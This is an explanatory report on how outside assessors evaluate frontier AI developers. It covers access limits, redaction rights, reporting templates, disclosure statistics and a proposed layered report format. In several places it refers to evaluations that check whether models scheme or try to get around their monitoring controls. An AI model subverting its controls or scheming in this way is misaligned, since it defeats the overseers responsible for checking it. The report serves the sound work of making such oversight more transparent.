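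Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the monitoring has a serious problem, and that the developer would refuse to attest 60 percent of the time if there were one. If the developer would also refuse 40 percent of the time when nothing was wrong, a refusal raises the chance of a problem only to 39 percent. If it would refuse just 5 percent of the time when nothing was wrong, a refusal raises the chance to 84 percent. An assessor can help readers judge how much weight to give a refusal by publishing how many attestations it requested and received, along with the developer's reasons for each refusal.

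Those numbers would also let readers detect selective attestation. If staff make 12 reassuring statements and eight worrying ones, and the company attests only to the reassuring ones, every staff statement in the report will be accurate and favourable. But readers who know the assessor requested 20 attestations will see that some are missing.

The procedure can also expose employees, because the assessor has to tell the company what it has heard in order to request an attestation. If only a few employees may talk to the assessor, the company might be able to guess who said it. thezvi points to a further deterrent, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more reluctant to volunteer bad news.

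### Whether it is enough to state the limits

Critics of the agreements mostly object that OpenAI controls what the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

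The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's September promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back". thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a large omission for readers who want assurance about the company as well as its models.

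OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The assessors don't claim to have employee-level access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable, and the pilot falls short of the "employee-equivalent access" that Apollo argued in September was required for meaningful external testing. They defend the pilot on the grounds that they can tell readers about the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and Transluce will document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard.

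The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that disclosing gaps can be useful. According to Mother Jones, the researchers spent only six days on site. They acknowledged in their report that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones used this admission to argue that the study was incomplete. Without it, critics would have had much less reason to question the findings.

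But an assessor can disclose only the gaps it knows about. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused a request for a particular set of logs. If nobody has mentioned those logs, Transluce won't know to ask for them, and its list of refused requests will understate what it wasn't shown. Conversations with employees can reveal such gaps, and Von Arx said that they "help you find your blind spots". The restrictions on talking to staff therefore also weaken the disclosures meant to compensate for those restrictions.

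As the emissions experiment suggests, general readers may not lower their confidence when a report merely states a limit. For each gap, the assessor should therefore explain the effect on the conclusion and say whether it saw the missing evidence. Two entries might read:

> We did not see the monitoring logs for August. We requested them on December 10, and the developer declined for security reasons, so we can't say whether the model tried to get around its controls that month. We saw the results of Test 11, which made us less confident in the safeguards. The developer redacted those results from this report to protect customer data, but we think it could have let us publish a summary without names.

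If an assessment has too many gaps of the kind in the first entry, the assessor can't reach a conclusion, even with full disclosure. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Without one, Apollo could still publish a useful report on what outsiders can and can't check at OpenAI, but readers would not learn whether the models subvert their controls.

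### Who has the last word on the text

The November agreements give assessors more freedom than METR had in June, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce says it has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public, so this wording could cover a great deal. If OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so.

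Apollo's terms offer more protection against misuse of redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A similar rule applies to access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable. But motives are hard to prove, and unfavourable evidence is often also confidential. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to assess its conclusions may therefore protect readers more than the rule about motives does.

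On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would give one assessor, METR, employee-like access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

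METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, attorney-client privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. A closed list is easier to enforce than a general right to protect non-public information, because METR can point out when a finding, such as one about a failed monitor, falls outside the list.

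The Financial Express piece describes similar public positions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without the developer's editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The companies' agreements differ more than these positions do. The piece suggests that companies should be able to correct errors, supply more evidence and identify real security risks, but that a dispute over wording shouldn't keep a finding from being published. Where publication might cause harm, an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to remove. That would settle the hardest disputes without leaving the final decision to either the developer or the assessor, although both would have to agree on the reviewer.

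Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information than METR. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review of a model's biology safeguards, readers should therefore ask whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. If no review appears, they can't tell whether SecureBio found a problem, found nothing worth reporting or never did the work.

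## What AI reporting templates ask for, and what published reports leave out

Published assessments of AI models often omit who paid for the work, how long it took and what the developer let the assessor see. Few laws require these details, so readers usually depend on the assessor and the developer to volunteer them. Several groups have written templates to make reports more uniform, some covering the tests and others the arrangement between assessor and developer. Readers need both kinds of information to judge a report's conclusions.

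### What each template covers

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose the broadest template. An audit card is a set of standard entries that an assessor can publish separately or add to a report or system card. The entries cover six features:

- the assessors' expertise and background
- what they evaluated and why, and what would make the results out of date
- how they ran the tests and how to interpret the scores
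- their access to the model, and their time, money and computing power
- how the developer selected them, who paid them and on what terms
- whether anyone independent reviewed the methods, and how readers can report errors.

Throughout the card, the assessor should justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. The imaginary biologists who made 4,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards might list as a limitation that they worked only in English. They might also state their assumption that a real attacker would be no more skilled than they are. If that assumption is wrong, their three successes understate the risk. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 25 earlier works on evaluation and found that reporting assumptions was a central concern in 23 of them.

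The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 (2025) sets minimum operating conditions for the arrangement between assessor and developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI among the Forum's founding members, and adds that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 therefore comes from assessors, who have some reason to set the minimum low. But a shared minimum also makes it harder for a developer to get weaker conditions from one assessor by threatening to hire another.

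STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, with a three-page template and worked examples. It is mainly for developers describing such tests in their own system cards. Outsiders can also use it to check whether a card gives enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were, even if no assessor was involved.

Results from biological evaluations can be hard to compare even when each report is detailed. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that is trying to make them more comparable (NTI, 2026). The group treats a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the model's settings, tools and safeguards, and the procedure includes the tasks and the evaluator's access. Suppose two reports give a model 60 percent on the same virology questions, but one assessor left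 the safeguards on and the other switched them off. The score with safeguards on is evidence of what a customer could get from the model, while the score with them off is evidence of what someone who stole a copy could get.

#### The institutes' guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has written joint guidance for outside assessors, *Best Practice* (2026). It is more technical than an audit card. Assessors should record the model version, the provider, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, and keep full logs of what the model did. They should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

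Suppose an assessor tries eight ways of putting the same biology questions to a model, and the scores range from 38 to 72 percent. If the report gives only the lowest score, the model looks less capable than it is. The highest score could also mislead, because the assessor might have adjusted the prompt to suit those particular questions. The guidance tells assessors to adjust their methods on one set of questions and take the final score from another. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the total for adjusting the method, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

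This makes the score fairer but less precise. With a 200-question test, an assessor might use three questions for experiments and 150 for adjustments, leaving 47 for the final score. If the model gets 33 of those right, or 70 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent. An assessor who adjusted and scored the method on all 200 questions could report 70 percent with an interval of 63 to 76. That report would look more precise, although its score is more likely to be inflated. Readers can tell which score is more trustworthy only if both assessors disclose how they divided the questions.

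The guidance also helps assessors decide what counts as a test when they list every test. Assessors run a test many times while fixing errors in their software, and a public list of all those runs would be useless. Under the guidance, they label each log to show whether it came from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. They could then list the final runs and state how many others there were. The guidance also describes preregistration, in which assessors document and approve their experiments before working with the model. If they publish that plan with the results, readers can compare the two and see what changed.

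But the guidance covers only automated tests of a model, mostly of its capabilities, and leaves out several kinds of work that matter most for safety. It would not cover the biologists' attempts, which are red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the safeguards), or Apollo's tests for scheming, which measure what a model tends to do. It would also exclude studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Many of the practices also suit tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, but the guidance leaves the problems specific to those tests to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

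The network built on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the draft in January. The draft's practices are voluntary, and one of its three sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote it for technical staff but also sought comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

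A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may confuse different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. For example, a model that gets the same 83 of 100 questions right every time could still do noticeably worse on similar questions.

CAISI has also produced a report template, which the Canadian institute cites in its AAIMES Network post. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that network members agree templates help, but that participants at a 2025 meeting with industry disagreed about how flexible they should be. A strict template makes reports easier to compare but fits some tests badly. For example, an entry for "number of questions" means little when the test is a month of red-teaming by two biologists.

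#### The templates item by item

| Item | What assessors should disclose or record | What readers may still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | The goal, scope and method (Staufer and colleagues), with each evaluation described separately (UK AISI) | Whether the list is complete |
| Tests dropped | Settings tried and discarded (the institutes' *Best Practice*) | Whether the assessor abandoned a whole test |
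| Results | How to interpret the scores (Staufer and colleagues), and how the assessor calculated and combined them (*Best Practice*) | Whether the results are good enough for the decision at hand |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or similar measures (*Best Practice*) | How far the score would change if the model had not recognised the test |
| Access | Type of access, time, money and computing power (Staufer and colleagues), and working conditions (AEF-1) | What the developer never mentioned to the assessor |
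| Independence | Selection and payment (Staufer and colleagues), conflicts of interest (AEF-1), and the relationship with the developer (AAIMES Network) | Whether any of this influenced the assessor |
| Limits | Limitations, assumptions and conditions that make the results out of date (Staufer and colleagues) | How much each limit weakens the conclusion |
| Redactions | The level of detail suited to each audience (AAIMES Network) | How many redactions there are, and who asked for them |

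The largest gap is that an assessor could complete every entry on an audit card for the tests it kept without mentioning any it abandoned. The EU's stricter rule for platform audits requires auditors to describe every test they planned.

Redactions are the other weak point. Staufer and colleagues accept them to protect sensitive information but don't address who should see an audit card, so the developer and the assessor have to settle that in their contract, as OpenAI did with its four assessors. A template could at least require the report to state how many passages the developer removed and the reason for each.

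### How much existing reports disclose

Staufer and colleagues also examined 20 reports on frontier models, published from October 2023 to February 2025 by developers and outside assessors. They scored each report on every feature and principle of the audit card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for comprehensive coverage. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the assessors had evaluated (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15).

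| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any limitations | 18 |
| Any assumptions | 12 |
| The assessors' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 |
| The assessors' background | 3 |
| Selection, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Conditions that would make the results out of date | 0 |

Only three reports included anything on selection or contracts, and these tended to describe the people hired to take the same tests so their results could be compared with the model's, not the team that did the evaluation.

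Outside assessors wrote seven of the 20 reports. METR wrote three, the UK AI Security Institute wrote or co-wrote three, and Apollo Research wrote one. These seven reports score just under 1.0 on average, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' 13. But all seven scored zero on selection and payment, even though independence is the main reason to prefer an outsider's report. Readers of those reports couldn't tell whether an assessor had no conflicts of interest or had chosen not to disclose them. A government institute, for example, may have thought its independence was obvious.

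Secrecy can't explain all the gaps, because the same company disclosed far more about some models than about others. The four Google DeepMind documents in the sample scored 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. An expert who writes evaluation reports told the researchers that assessors leave out details about themselves partly because they lack time and partly because they think the technical description is enough to show the quality of the work. Other interviewees said that people in the field judge assessors mostly by reputation. Reputation may be enough for a few dozen specialists who know each other, but it is little help to an insurer or a hospital.

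These scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a report on poor work can still score well. For example, a report would get full marks for the item on methods review if the assessor wrote that nobody had reviewed its methods and justified that decision. The scale is also coarse, and the researchers chose the 20 reports instead of sampling them at random.

The sampled reports also predate the institutes' guidance, and some later reports disclose more. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text. The sampled reports almost always left out contractual details of this kind.

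Staufer and colleagues found that existing rules did little to encourage such disclosures. They checked 21 laws, policies and other governance documents, including company safety frameworks. Eight required or recommended disclosing matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two covered the assessor's access and resources. The Illinois audit law, which came after this count, requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest.

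Until more reports describe the assessor's access, readers shouldn't assume it was extensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have not included access to the developer's live internal systems. Without that access, an assessor may be able to measure what a model can do but will struggle to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are sufficient.

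### The Hugging Face investigation as a report

The August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, by METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, shows what these disclosures can add. It discloses that the researchers spent six days on site, that OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers.

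A report that disclosed only the six days and the credits would get at least one point for access and resources on Staufer and colleagues' scale, and another for payment. None of the seven outside reports in their sample got points for both.

The value of the credits falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole assessment at AAL-1, their lowest level. Credits for analysing records are less of a temptation than a fee, but a reader might ask whether METR could have done the work without them, since an assessor that relies on the developer for computing power also depends on the developer's goodwill.

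The six days on site are harder to interpret. Two people might do 100 hours of work in that time, while ten might do 500. The researchers could also have continued the analysis after they left. To judge whether six days was enough, a reader would need the total hours and a description of what the researchers could do only at OpenAI's offices.

The admission about AI agents matters most because it affects how much readers can trust the findings. Human researchers are more likely to catch an agent's false alarms than the problems it misses, since they will look at whatever it flags but may never open the records it doesn't flag. The institutes' *Best Practice* recommends that assessors who use AI to scan transcripts check its output against human judgments on a representative sample.

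Suppose AI agents go through 10,000 records, flag 500 as important and pass over the other 9,500. Researchers then read a random sample of 200 of those 9,500 and find four that the agents should have flagged. That 2 percent rate suggests the agents missed about 190 records in all, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 480. At the top of that range, the agents could have missed almost as many important records as they found, even if all 500 flags were correct.

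A report with those figures would be much more informative than a general warning that the agents' judgment was worse. Readers could see that an account of the main events was probably sound, because many records would describe them. They could also see that a statement such as "we found no sign of X" was weak, because one important record could be among the hundreds that the agents missed.

Readers also can't tell what OpenAI withheld by knowing the days on site, the payment and the use of AI agents. To show this, the report would need to list what the researchers requested and didn't get, as Transluce has promised to do for its pilot.

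### A report in layers

Supporters of full listing and supporters of restricted lists could both accept a report in three layers. The first is a single page with the conclusion, the level of assurance, the scope and the main limits. The second is a public schedule of every test the assessor planned. The third is a restricted annex with details too dangerous or sensitive to publish.

For the imaginary developer whose safeguards the assessor examined over half a year, the first page might read:

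> We examined whether, from January 1 to June 30, the developer's biology safeguards operated as section 4 of its safety framework requires. We give limited assurance, the lower of two levels. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the safeguards failed in any important way, but we would have missed some failures that more work could find. We planned 12 tests and completed 10. One found that a filter was off for three hours. We did not test retrained copies of the model, so our conclusion does not cover anyone who can modify it. The developer paid us $450,000 and removed two passages from the schedule of tests. Our conclusion lapses if the developer replaces the filter.

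The schedule would have 12 numbered entries, including the two for tests the assessor couldn't complete. Each entry would give the test's purpose, the planned and actual amounts of work, the result with its uncertainty, and the failures the test could have caught. The assessor could give a dangerous test a vague name but couldn't leave it out. The annex would contain the prompts, successful attack methods and logs under the same numbers.

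Accountants' SOC reports already separate a general conclusion from the detailed tests, but they restrict the whole list of tests. A layered report makes the list public and restricts only the hazardous or confidential details. Supporters of full listing would have to accept that outsiders can't repeat every test, and supporters of restriction that the public will see every failure, including ones the assessor considered unimportant.

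The institutes are moving in this direction. According to UK AISI, their network agrees that assessors should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists without leaving out technical detail. The Canadian institute's AAIMES Network post calls for "layered disclosure". But the network hadn't agreed on what to share when it published its list of open questions, and a layered format doesn't determine what belongs in the schedule and what belongs in the annex.

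#### Problems the layers would address

The format would make selective reporting much harder to hide, because the numbers of planned and completed tests would be on the first page. It would also limit the effect of padding, because even if an assessor wrote a 90-page schedule, every report would have a first page of the same length, and most readers would stop there. That page could explain the level of assurance and name the claims the assessor checked, two things that readers in the experiments often misunderstood.

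A layered report would also help policymakers. Staufer and colleagues' interviewees said that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level, while other evaluators use the technical detail. Policymakers could read the first page, and evaluators could use the schedule. A journalist or rival assessor who studies the schedule can also warn other readers if the first page is too favourable.

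#### Problems that would remain

Some people who read only the first page will still trust the conclusion too much, since stating a gap made no significant difference to readers in the emissions experiment. Explaining what the gap means, as the example does for retrained copies, may work better, but that needs testing with readers.

The assessor would still have to choose which limits to put on the first page. If there are 15 limits and room for only four, a developer will argue for the mildest. Readers of the schedule could spot a bad choice, but only after the first page had shaped news coverage.

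Nor would a schedule remove blind spots that all the tests share, although its entries could state what the tests had in common.

Redactions could undo much of the benefit. If a developer can remove whole entries, the schedule becomes another summary, and readers must again trust whoever edited it. The contract should therefore let the developer remove a test's description but not its number, status or result. If a result is itself dangerous, the developer should be allowed to delay disclosing it but not to remove it. Someone outside the developer's management also needs to see the annex.

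Even a complete report may contain false statements. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a template can't verify what assessors write in it, and that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

They also warn that thorough reporting takes time that small organisations may not have. If each entry takes two hours to write and check, a schedule of 60 tests takes 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. An AAL-1 assessment lasts only a few weeks, and that person could have spent those hours testing. Assessors could save some time by filling in the settings, dates and numbers of attempts directly from labelled logs, but they would still have to write out what each test could have missed.
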